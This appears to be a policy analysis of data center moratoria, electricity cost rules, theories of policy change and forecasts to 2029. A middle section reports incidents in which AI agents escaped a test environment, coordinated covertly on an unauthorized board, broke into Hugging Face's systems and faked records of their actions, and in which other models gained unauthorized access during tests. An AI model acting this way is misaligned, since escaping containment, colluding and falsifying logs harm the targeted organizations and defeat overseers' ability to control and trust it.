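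Supporters reply that Congress could have passed AI laws without a moratorium but hasn't. They see a halt as a way to make companies negotiate. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls it "the only leverage we have" for bringing AI under democratic control. If companies lose enough money while construction is halted, they may accept rules they would otherwise fight.

That argument depends on companies having nowhere else to build, so it is much stronger for a national halt than for a county's. It also depends on what the people imposing the halt ask for. New York tied its pause to a study of data centers' environmental effects, and Hinojosa wants protections for electricity customers and more power for communities. If they succeed, companies will face better rules on their buildings, but nothing will change for AI models. AI Now's proposal has the same limit, because AI Now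 wants a temporary national halt so that states, towns and utility commissions can write their own protections from data center development.

The Sanders bill includes demands for AI rules, but it has so many other conditions that Congress might never meet them all. A halt with fewer conditions and a fixed end date would be easier to pass and would give both sides a reason to negotiate. However, the end date would weaken supporters' leverage because companies could wait for the halt to expire.

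Another argument for limits on data centers is that they could protect some human work in the long run. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that people will keep finding paid work as long as computing is scarce. Suppose a company can earn $100 by using an hour of computing to design a drug, or $20 by using it to keep accounts. If it has only one hour, it will design the drug and pay a person to do the accounts, even if AI is better than people at both. With unlimited computing, it could use AI for both.

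The same article warns that bans now could cut off the main source of American growth, costing jobs and retirement savings. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* argues that AI investment is already a bubble and that slowing construction could reduce the damage if it bursts. Either way, the economic effects matter for AI safety because Congress would face great pressure to end a halt that voters blamed for a recession.

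Scarcity would also benefit the companies that already own data centers. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* opposes a moratorium partly on the grounds that it would further concentrate wealth. Left-wing critics disagree about the remedy. ZNetwork's *is the ai industry reformable* argues that the Sanders bill is too weak because it leaves the industry's basic structure intact.

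### Allies who oppose data centers for other reasons

Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. She has some reason to worry, since all 20 co-sponsors of the House bill are Democrats, according to Heffernan. Purser also allows that the bill could have the opposite effect and prompt Republicans to think harder about governing AI. Senator Hawley's support for a moratorium shows that the idea can appeal to some Republicans, but a bipartisan coalition would need many more of them.

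Masley worries more about the claims that come with the backlash. If AI safety advocates repeat false statistics about water because they help the cause, people who check the numbers will have reason to distrust the advocates about everything else. People who believe that data centers waste enormous resources on useless chatbots may also become less willing to consider that AI could be powerful. Their anger at the industry wouldn't make them allies on model safety, because they don't expect the models to become dangerous.

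Some supporters think an alliance could change those people's minds. A reader replying to Purser's article compared it to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, young renters and socialists who dislike one another. Similarly, legislation that addresses someone's electricity costs might get that person to listen to an argument about AI. This is plausible, and advocates could do it without repeating bad statistics. Masley himself wants AI safety advocates to talk with opponents of data centers, as long as the advocates say what they believe.

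Masley also worries that a moratorium could satisfy voters who want someone to "do something" about AI. If one candidate promises to ban data centers and another proposes strict safety rules for AI models, he fears voters will see the first as tougher on AI companies, even if the ban would barely affect the most dangerous systems. Once the ban passes, a proposal to regulate models may look like an unnecessary second AI bill.

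The moratorium's main sponsors have not treated a halt on data center construction as a substitute for regulating AI directly. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who also supports a national moratorium, introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Heffernan reports that the bills would also stop all work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department issued safety rules.

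That is weak evidence about other legislators, because Sanders and Casar already cared about AI. A legislator who supports a moratorium because of noise complaints may have no interest in the second bill. New York has both a data center moratorium and a law on frontier models, but the AI law came first, so New York isn't a test of Masley's fear either.

### When each side would be right

Limits on data centers would do little to delay AI as long as states act one at a time, exempt projects already under construction and let companies send their chips elsewhere. Under those conditions, even a pause in Texas would probably delay AI by less than three weeks, and pauses in most other states would delay it much less. Several large states acting together could delay AI by months if companies couldn't find other sites quickly.

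Supporters would be right if Congress halted new capacity nationwide, including chip upgrades, and kept the chips from going abroad. Masley says this is the main way he could be badly wrong, and he thinks such a policy might be good. But the halt would have to lead to AI rules or an agreement with China before China caught up, and the rough figures above suggest that leaves about two years. Because an agency can easily spend more than a year writing a single rule, Purser's question about how to use the time would need an answer before the halt began.

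State and local limits could still matter politically, even if they hardly delay AI. They would help AI safety if they brought in legislators who had never worked on AI and then voted to regulate AI models. But those legislators might decide that limiting data centers had already dealt with AI, or Republicans might come to see all AI regulation as part of a campaign against data centers, and either would hurt AI safety. There isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether help or harm is more likely, since most of the officials who won on the issue in November haven't yet cast a vote in office.

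## What does research on policy change say about when rules get made?

Governments often leave a problem alone for years and then legislate on it within months. Political scientists have several explanations for this, based on cases such as health care, nuclear power, oil spills and smoking. The explanations differ on what leads to a new rule and how long the chance to pass it lasts.

### Problems, proposals and politics

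John Kingdon set out the best-known explanation of when policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to the political scientist Mucciaroni, he interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mainly on transportation and health. Kingdon concluded that three processes run largely separately. In one, officials and the public come to see a condition as a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the third, elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians want to do. The three sometimes come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, an opportunity that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

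According to a summary of Kingdon's account in Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a policy window can open when a new problem arises, the government changes or the national mood shifts. It can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal wins out.

On Kingdon's account, a law that passes soon after a crisis was usually drafted before it. If a blackout in March makes a state legislature pay close attention to data centers, and its session ends in May, advocates who already have a bill and a sponsor have two months to pass it. Advocates who start drafting in March may finish in time for the next session, when legislators are busy with something else.

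Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the sudden, harmful events that can open a window for policy change. He argued that such an event matters most where an organized group already works on the problem and has a proposal ready. His book *After Disaster* contrasts two accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 did visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already highly polarized. Even with 14 years of earlier work, Congress took about 17 months after the spill to complete the Oil Pollution Act.

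### Sudden change after long stability

Kingdon's theory concerns single opportunities. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at whole policy areas over several decades. They found long periods of stability alternating with bursts of rapid change in areas such as nuclear power, smoking and auto safety, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium.

During the stable periods, a small group of specialists and interested companies makes most decisions, and few outsiders pay attention. The group keeps control partly because people think well of the subject or find it dull. If that view changes, critics can take the issue to a court, committee or level of government that was not involved before. Its involvement attracts more attention and more participants, which makes further change more likely.

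Nuclear power is the standard example. In their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they were just as sure that it was dangerous. The theory implies that the number of rules made last year is a poor guide to the number made next year, because rulemaking may pick up after a quiet decade or go quiet for another decade after a busy year.

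### Why attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) explains why the busy periods end by describing five stages of public attention. In the first, a bad condition exists but only experts and interest groups worry about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which believes that the government can quickly fix the problem. In the third, people gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, some become discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer issue takes its place. In the last, attention is low but occasionally returns.

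New agencies and programs usually survive into that last stage, so a rule can outlast the public interest that produced it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory on the history of federal organizations and found, consistent with the theory, that activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. An advocate who waits until the public has calmed down may therefore have missed the best time to create a new agency.

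Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These generally harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack, or have lost, the drama that keeps a subject in the news.

### How states copy one another

Research on policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another, explains timing differently. Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) compared how quickly states had adopted 88 programs. A few states, including New York, tended to lead, and others took cues from a leader in their region.

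Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry made this more precise in a 1990 study of state lotteries. For each year, they estimated the chance that a state without a lottery would adopt one. The chance was higher in election years, when the state's finances were poor, and when neighboring states had lotteries. This approach comes closer to predicting dates than the other theories do, but it needs a record of many earlier adoptions.

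A 2008 study of smoking restrictions in American cities, by Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, found that governments also adopt each other's policies for different reasons. A city may learn from another's results, compete with it economically or simply imitate it. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect of the three. Learning takes longer to begin because cities have to wait for results.

### Which theory fits the rules on buildings?

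Rules on who pays for electricity developed gradually, mostly through the work of utilities, regulators and large customers. Texas, FERC and Ohio's utility regulators had all acted by the end of 2025, before polls found majorities against data centers.

Siting rules changed much more suddenly. Voters went from strong support for construction to majority opposition in about 13 months. Within another seven months, New York had a statewide pause and local voters had approved almost every limit on their ballots. Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits this period best. The image of data centers changed from a source of jobs and tax revenue to a cause of higher bills and noise. Opponents also took the issue from planning boards and utility commissions to governors and voters, who had seldom dealt with it before.

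But attention to data centers changed more than their construction did. Local bans had delayed only three projects, and most of the measures that state legislatures adopted by July 2026 did not impose new rules on data centers. Jones and Baumgartner count only "large-scale departures from the past" as the sudden changes their theory describes. The politics of data centers has easily changed that much, but most of the resulting laws do not yet depart that far from the past.

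Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July 2026. Some probably copied other states, but it is hard to separate copying from states reacting to the same news and rising electricity prices. A researcher could compare the wording of the bills, or check whether states whose neighbors had acted moved sooner than similar states elsewhere. The local caps on electrical demand are stronger evidence of copying, because many towns chose 25 MW and nothing about a town's land or water explains that number. Campaigners may have borrowed it from the Ohio utility's terms, which use the same threshold, or from each other.

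States can't have learned much from one another's pauses. Texas paused grid approvals only weeks after New York's order, before anyone could know whether the order had lowered electricity bills. If Shipan and Volden's finding about cities applies here, this copying could fade quickly unless the early pauses produce results that other states want.

Economic competition between states could delay regulation or help it spread. Many states came to offer tax incentives partly because they risked losing projects without them. The same fear discourages a state from being the first to impose a pause. But once one state has acted, its neighbor may receive the blocked projects and face the same angry hearings, which would give it a reason to follow.

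Kingdon's theory best fits the federal law that President Trump signed in December. Kingdon expected supporters of an existing proposal to attach it to whatever problem officials were trying to solve. The law's sponsors had published their text by September 30, before the election showed how strongly voters felt. The law tied faster permits, which the energy industry wanted, to voters' worries about electricity bills. The sponsors also had a deadline, the end of the old Congress.

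Downs's conditions suggest that public interest in siting will fade sooner than interest in costs. Siting meets two of his three conditions, because few Americans live beside a data center and the companies that benefit are powerful. It won't meet the third while new projects keep producing dramatic local fights. The cost dispute doesn't meet even the first, because electricity prices affect nearly everyone. As of late November, no poll clearly showed that opposition to data centers had started to fall.

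### What followed the break-in at Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 are a better test of Birkland's theory because they were sudden and can be dated. On July 21, OpenAI said that its AI models had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI tools. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* calls this the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

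On August 26, two research groups, Redwood Research and METR, released more alarming details in an independent review. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents successfully faked records of their own actions, though on a small scale. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for about a week.

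The official responses in Washington came fairly quickly, but none of them created a binding duty:

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Response | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | 20 | 19 House members ask for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| September 15 | 56 | 10 House members from both parties ask their leaders for AI legislation | None |
| September 29 | 70 | President Trump and six technology companies sign an accord | Voluntary |
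| September 30 | 71 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI companies | No new rule |
| November 19 | 121 | House members launch an AI safety caucus | None |

The companies that signed the White House accord promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. Nobody can enforce the accord or the administration's earlier pledge on electricity costs. The accord could make a law less likely if members of Congress decide that the companies have dealt with the problem. In Kingdon's account, this is one of the ways a window for policy change closes.

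The FTC investigation may not belong in this sequence. The official confirmed the investigation to Reuters in September, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The incidents may have widened it or made it more urgent, but they can't have started it.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has the clearest link to the incidents. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) cites both companies' incidents as reasons for creating it. The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, and to have developers and technical experts brief members after any serious incident. As an informal group, it can't send a bill to the House floor or force a company to testify. Its usefulness will probably depend on whether its members agree on a proposal before the next incident.

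Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans.

The federal government did issue a binding rule on computing in the same months, but it dealt with a different problem and would not have stopped an American company's agents from leaving a test environment in the United States. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued its restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, which Lau and colleagues describe as part of the response to the Nvidia scandal. The rule came only 18 days after the Megaspeed case became front-page news. Few agencies can write a complicated export rule that fast, and officials had been trying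 to control foreign customers' use of rented chips since January 2024, so the scandal may have hastened the rule but did not start the work on it.

### Why the responses differed

On September 16, the House passed its bill on data centers' electricity costs, and the 10 members who wanted AI legislation released their letter. House Speaker Mike Johnson then canceled the next day's votes, and members left early for a recess that would last through the midterms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House had time for one of the two subjects, and its leaders chose the one that could help them with voters worried about electricity bills.

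The leaders' views mattered too. Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to write AI rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Trump called fears about AI a hoax and argued that the government already had enough authority over the companies. On electricity costs, though, both parties wanted credit for a solution.

Opponents of a data center can also appeal to many more officials than people who want to regulate AI developers can. If a county refuses to restrict a data center, they can turn to the utility commission, the governor or, through a ballot initiative, the voters, all of whom already have some legal power to act. A zoning board can't require OpenAI to isolate its agents. States can regulate AI developers, as California and New York already do, but most people who wanted a response to the break-in looked to Congress.

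Birkland's condition helps explain the rest. AI safety groups were organized, and dozens of bipartisan AI bills had come out of committee. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four bills that the letter's signers wanted to move:

- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the FTC set standards for public reporting on training data and algorithms.
- The CREATE AI Act would give researchers access to computing.
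- The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act concerns how federal agencies use AI.
- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require reports on data centers' environmental effects.

Congress had four proposals ready, but they fit the newly visible problem poorly because none is mainly about keeping AI agents inside a test environment or reporting their escapes. A town that objects to a data center has a much simpler proposal available, since it can copy another town's moratorium and change the name.

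Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from getting a government to choose one proposal over its competitors. The break-in put the issue on the agenda very quickly. Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act might help with getting a proposal chosen, though it came after the incidents. Lau and colleagues report that the revision would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models.

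The harm was also hard to see. An oil spill leaves dead birds on a beach, and a data center's neighbors can hear its fans, but the break-in left mostly technical records that few voters will read. In this respect it resembles Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*. The comparison isn't perfect, because most Republican voters also want more regulation of AI, so the opposition is stronger among party leaders than among the public.

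It is too early to conclude that the incidents won't lead to a law. If Congress took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez*, a law would come in December 2027. The backlash against data centers also built for more than a year before most of the siting rules appeared.

### Why the theories seldom give dates

Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong. When a law passes, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable political change that came before it. When nothing passes, they can conclude that one of the three was missing. To test the theory, a researcher would have to identify open windows before the vote and record the cases in which nothing followed. Baumgartner and Jones have a similar difficulty. They can explain why change comes in bursts, but the publisher of *Agendas and Instability* describes those bursts as "unpredictable".

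Some policy windows, the periods when change is possible, open on a schedule. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) examined how far this was true in Canada, using mentions of issues such as acid rain, capital punishment and the nuclear industry in parliamentary debates and committees between 1977 and 1992. Such records can show whether politicians discuss a subject at regular times or in response to outside events. They can't show how often predictions about new laws are right, because politicians can discuss a subject for years without passing anything.

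The diffusion studies produce probabilities, but researchers usually fit their models to policies that have already spread to many states. Only two legislatures had passed a statewide data center moratorium by July 2026, far too few to estimate how much one state's decision raises the chance that another state will do the same.

Even people who follow a bill closely can misjudge its chances. The period after the midterms was an obvious time for Congress to finish the permitting bill, with a known end date. Yet TD Cowen put the bill's chances at only 25% a few weeks before it became law. The estimate may still have been sound, since something with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. Judging the firm's skill would take a long record of its forecasts, including those for bills that failed.

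## How likely is each kind of rule, and by when?

Governments already regulate some data centers, so a useful forecast has to name a kind of rule, a place and a date. The table does this for eight outcomes. The percentages are the author's judgments as of early December 2026 and are too rough for a five-point difference to mean anything. Three of the deadlines fall on January 20, 2029, when President Trump's term ends.

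| Outcome | Deadline | Author's judgment | What could change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new statewide pause outside New York, by order or by law | End of 2027 | Very likely (95%) | New governors dropping their promises |
| A statewide pause in the form of a law, in any state | End of 2027 | Likely (80%) | Governors preferring their own orders |
| State cost rules in at least six of the ten states with the most data center capacity | End of 2027 | Likely (75%) | Electricity prices |
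| A final FERC rule on what data centers pay for transmission | January 20, 2029 | Likely (85%) | Delay at FERC, or a court order |
| A federal moratorium on construction | January 20, 2029 | Very unlikely (1%) | A change of mind by Trump |
| A federal duty to report AI computing in the United States | January 20, 2029 | Unlikely (15%) | A serious AI incident |
| A binding EU efficiency label for data centers | End of 2027 | Likely (80%) | Disputes over confidential data |
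| EU minimum efficiency standards in force | End of 2028 | Unlikely (10%) | A power shortage in Europe |

A pause counts if it legally stops a state from approving large new data centers, even if it exempts many projects. The first row counts only new pauses. Governor Abbott's halt in Texas, which lasted until November 17, would count as the second statewide pause under a looser definition.

### Base rates from earlier bills

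Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. The best count for data center bills comes from Bernard, who reviewed 473 of them in August. Legislatures had adopted 47 (about 10%) by the end of July, and only 16 (about 3% of the 473) imposed new rules on data centers.

The 473 bills almost certainly include some from Congress, though Bernard doesn't say so outright. He describes nearly 400 bills from the previous 12 months as coming from "statehouses and the US Congress", and he notes that none of the 47 adopted measures is federal. Without his 43 federal bills, the total is 430, and the rates rise only slightly, to 11% and 3.7%. The rate for Congress was zero, which would have been a poor predictor of the next five months, because BAAJA, the permitting law with cost rules for data centers, passed in December.

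The passage rate per bill also greatly understates the chance that some state will act. If 15 states each consider one moratorium bill with a 3.4% chance of becoming law, the chance that all 15 fail is about 60% (0.966^15), so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. That rises to 79% if each bill has a 10% chance. Legislators also file several versions of one idea and expect to pass only one, so a state can end up with a law and a long list of failed bills.

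The calculation assumes that states decide independently, but they respond to the same electricity prices and election results. The chance that no state acts, or that many do, is therefore higher than calculated.

Bernard's count stops in July, so it misses seven more laws that California's governor signed in September. According to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, these mostly concern disclosure, environmental studies and protection of the grid. More seriously, the count covers only bills and leaves out executive orders. Governors imposed both statewide pauses of 2026, while none of the moratorium bills introduced in 15 states by mid-July had become law by early December.

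### Published forecasts and market prices

Few people have published a probability for any of these outcomes. The best known is TD Cowen's 25% for BAAJA, which The Standard reported on November 9. That evening the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on the bill. Supporters had hoped for 15 to 20 Democrats and got 21, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026). By the next morning, that vote was much better evidence of the bill's chances than the 25% estimate. Support then fell to 62 votes on final passage, so TD Cowen was right that many Democrats had doubts.

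Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 54 cents as a 54% chance. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* showed that price in June for a contract on Kalshi, one of the largest of these markets. The price is weak evidence because only about $30 was available to trade against and about ten cents' worth of trading took place in a day, so one person with a modest budget could have moved it a long way. Someone was also offering to sell at 52 cents, below the displayed price.

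Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* describes a busier contract, with 260 traders and a volume of $38,162. It pays only if a bill becomes law by December 31, 2026. Kalshi's rules likewise require a statewide pause to have "become law". Governor Hochul imposed New York's pause by executive order, so if she vetoes the legislature's bill this month, both contracts could resolve to "no" even though New York will have had a pause for more than five months by then. It helps to check exactly what a contract pays for before relying on its price.

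Even busy markets can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Betting on the Ballot*, from HR NEWS, reports on a study of 645 primary elections, conducted by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than Kalshi's prices the day before implied. At that rate, a candidate priced at 20% would win about 26% of the time. The study comes from an advocacy group and covers primaries rather than bills, so it doesn't justify adjusting every market price by the same amount. But it is a reason to doubt prices that imply an unexpected law is nearly impossible.

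Analysts have mostly made predictions without numbers. In July, the Manhattan Institute called restrictions in other states "almost certainly coming". In September, Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* predicted that more governors would follow Texas and Pennsylvania in changing environmental permits or grid connections. Both predictions look right so far, but neither included a date, which made them hard to get wrong. The bank ING's forecast is more useful. The Standard reports that ING thinks sweeping federal limits on construction are unlikely while Trump is in office, which gives a reason for the forecast and a point at which to revisit it.

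### A second statewide pause

New Mexico is the most likely place for the next pause. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to sign an executive order pausing new large data centers on her first day in office, until the state has rules for them, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*. Her spokesperson repeated the promise after the election. She doesn't need a vote in the legislature, which her fellow Democrats control.

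Governors-elect Gina Hinojosa of Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia also campaigned on a moratorium. If each of the three has only a 60% chance of imposing one by the end of 2027, and they decide independently, the chance that none does is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Capstone reports that both candidates for governor of Ohio promised some kind of halt. Republican Vivek Ramaswamy promised an order on his first day that would stop projects until the legislature passed a law. Democrat Amy Acton's "conditional moratorium" would stop only projects that failed to meet her standards, such as paying the full cost of utility upgrades, and might not count as a pause.

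New York's experience should encourage other governors. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports an August poll by Siena University in which voters supported her pause by two to one. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the legislature's stricter bill. A governor who copies Hochul can therefore please most voters without starting an all-out fight with the industry. But Hochul reversed her position within two months, so governors' public statements may be an unreliable basis for forecasts.

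The main reason for doubt is that politicians may lose interest. New Mexico state representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a moratorium in July and heard that it was "dead on arrival", now worries that colleagues who came to support it won't follow through after the election. Voters might not punish them much for that. In an October poll by Quinnipiac University, only 2% of likely voters in New York called data centers the most important issue in the governor's race, against 22% for the economy. But it would be awkward for a governor to break a promise to act on the first day, and only one governor needs to keep it.

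A pause passed as a law is less certain because it also needs a legislature's approval. New York's pending bill and a New Mexico proposal for a pause of perhaps 18 months have the best chances. Kristina Ortez, a New Mexico representative drafting the permanent rules, expects agencies to need 18 to 24 months to write them, so an 18-month pause could expire before the rules are ready. In Colorado, state representative Junie Joseph is drafting a moratorium on the largest sites, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*. Governor-elect Phil Weiser seems more interested in regulating data centers than in stopping them, and sees them as a possible source of jobs where coal plants are closing.

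Illinois has a moratorium bill too, which Representative Laura Faver Dias filed when talks over the POWER Act broke down. According to CBS News, the state's main coalition of environmental groups now wants a full halt until a comprehensive law passes. The push for a halt could make a deal easier, since the industry would have more to lose if talks failed again. But the coalition would also have less reason to accept a weak law.

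### Cost rules in the states and at FERC

State cost rules have the broadest support of any kind of rule in the table. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* lists new laws protecting ratepayers in Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey. Those four states have much less data center capacity than Virginia or Texas, so their laws are better evidence that the idea has spread than that it covers much of the industry. In Colorado, even Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell, who wants to leave most regulation to cities and counties, thinks both parties can agree that a data center shouldn't raise its neighbors' utility bills.

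Utility commissions can also impose these rules under powers they already have. The industry can't easily object, because it promised the White House that it would pay its own way. The likelihood is 75%, not higher, because the outcome requires six states and details could disqualify some of them. For example, terms for one utility, such as those for AEP Ohio, may not cover the rest of the state. A law can also require a commission to write a rule, and data centers may then wait years to find out what they owe.

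Colorado shows that a popular idea can still fail. Two competing bills failed there at the end of the 2026 session. One would have made large data centers pay their own energy costs and, from 2031, match their annual use with renewable power. The other offered tax breaks. A last-minute attempt to combine them didn't win enough support. Legislators who agree about household energy bills can disagree about clean energy and subsidies, so a cost rule is more likely to pass as a separate bill.

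The federal cost rule now depends on FERC. The agency has to propose a rule on transmission prices by about March 3, 2027, and finish it within another year. A final rule before the end of 2027 would come more than two months before FERC's deadline, and agencies rarely finish a rule this complicated that early. The deadline in the table allows for almost a year of delay. Grid operators and utilities would then need time to change their rates, so data centers may not pay under the new rule until late 2028 or later.

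FERC will also have to reverse its 1994 pricing policy. Freedom Bunker notes that the policy doesn't allow a utility to charge a customer for both the existing grid and new upgrades, while the law requires data centers to pay for both. Companies that object will probably sue, but a new rule normally stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. BAAJA also strengthens FERC's position, because Congress told the agency to make the change.

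Sources differ on which data centers have to pay. Freedom Bunker cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, for the claim that the November amendments extended the protections to data centers of all sizes. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* describes the bill the Senate passed later that month as covering those above 20 MW. The difference matters to a company with a small data center, but a campus for training AI is far above 20 MW and would be covered either way.

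### Why a federal moratorium would need Trump

A moratorium bill would first need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. It would then go to Trump, whom PBS describes as a leading champion of the industry. He has said that if he were a mayor or governor with the chance to attract a big data center, he would "absolutely want it".

Congress needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber to override a veto, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, so even if they all voted for a moratorium, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Not every Democrat would vote for it. The House moratorium bill has only 20 co-sponsors, and Democrats such as Representative Gottheimer and Senators Fetterman and Warner oppose a moratorium.

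BAAJA illustrates how high that bar is. It had authors from both parties and the president's endorsement, and it passed the House by 249 to 176 and the Senate by 62 to 33. Neither margin would have been enough to override a veto, which would have taken 284 votes in the House and 64 in the Senate with the same number of members voting.

The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House by 417 to 3, well above the two-thirds needed there to override a veto. Presidents seldom veto bills with that much support, so until January 2029 new federal rules will mostly be ones that Trump can accept. Those could include more cost rules, and perhaps limits on noise or secrecy in places where Republican voters are angry. They won't include a national halt unless he changes his mind.

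Democrats could try to get a halt indirectly by attaching it to a spending bill, so that Trump would have to accept it or risk a government shutdown. But they would be risking a shutdown over a policy that divides their own party, and he could still refuse. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the odds of a halt after January 20, 2029 will be much higher than 1%, but probably still below 50% unless the party has also won 60 Senate seats or changed the filibuster rules.

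### A federal duty to report computing

The outcome in the table is a requirement that companies in the United States tell a federal agency how many AI chips or how much computing capacity they have, or when they use that capacity for a large training run. Requirements to report electricity demand, water use or chip exports don't count. No bill close to passing Congress would create such a requirement, and Trump ended the last one on the first day of his second term.

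A president could create one quickly, though. Biden's order needed no new law, and companies received the first mandatory survey 88 days after he signed it. Trump could do the same, but he has shown no interest in doing so and has argued that the government already has enough authority over AI companies. The 15% in the table mostly reflects the chance that an incident makes him, or a large majority in Congress, want the information.

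The kind of rule that follows an incident would depend on the kind of incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the government didn't need a list of data centers to find out who was responsible, and a count of chips wouldn't have helped. The proposals that followed dealt with audits and incident reports. If an unknown group trained a dangerous model on a cluster that no agency knew existed, the case for reporting requirements would be much easier to make. An attack traced to chips in another country would more likely lead to stricter export controls.

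### Rules outside the United States

Other governments don't depend on Trump or the American election calendar, and some have already made much progress on their rules. The European Commission has missed one target date for its efficiency label, but it has a revised draft and almost 13 months left before the deadline in the table. Minimum standards are much less likely to be in force by the end of 2028, because the Commission is still assessing whether they are needed and would then have to draft and adopt them. Existing sites would probably get extra time to comply.

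Malaysia could require companies to report computing before the United States does, if it carries out its trade minister's plan to make data center operators disclose their chip imports. A binding requirement there by the end of 2027 seems about 65% likely. American pressure over smuggled chips gives the government a strong reason to act, but Malaysia has only announced the policy.

### The calendar from now to 2029

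Most of the decisions on state rules will come in the first half of 2027, when new governors take office and several legislatures are in session:

| Date | What happens | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2026 | Illinois negotiators hope to have a new text | Whether the outgoing assembly votes on rules before its successor takes over in January |
| December 31, 2026 | Hochul's time to decide on the moratorium bill runs out | Whether New York's pause also becomes a law |
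| January 2027 | A new Congress meets; sessions open in Colorado (January 11), New Mexico, Arizona, Texas and Washington | Pauses by order in New Mexico and perhaps Texas, and the first new bills |
| About March 3, 2027 | FERC's proposed rule is due | How data centers would share the cost of transmission |
| March 2027 | New Mexico's 60-day session ends | A moratorium law and permanent rules |
| Late May 2027 | Texas's 140-day session ends | SB 338 |
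| About July 2027 | New York's pause ends, if the state finishes its study on time | Whether permits resume or Hochul extends the halt |
| September 1, 2027 | SB 338 takes effect, if it passes | Rules on cooling, water reports, the grid and tax breaks in Texas |
| March 2028 | FERC's final rule is due | The federal cost rule |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | Whether a federal moratorium becomes possible |
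| January 20, 2029 | Trump's term ends | Whether a new president restores the duty to report computing |

New Mexico's 60-day session is short for all the data center measures its legislators are considering: a moratorium, a broad bill on energy, water and hiring, limits on a type of tax-favored bond, and an outright ban. Ortez told KRWG that the broad bill could apply to existing data centers, but nobody had drafted it by late autumn. A moratorium is the easiest of these measures to finish in that time.

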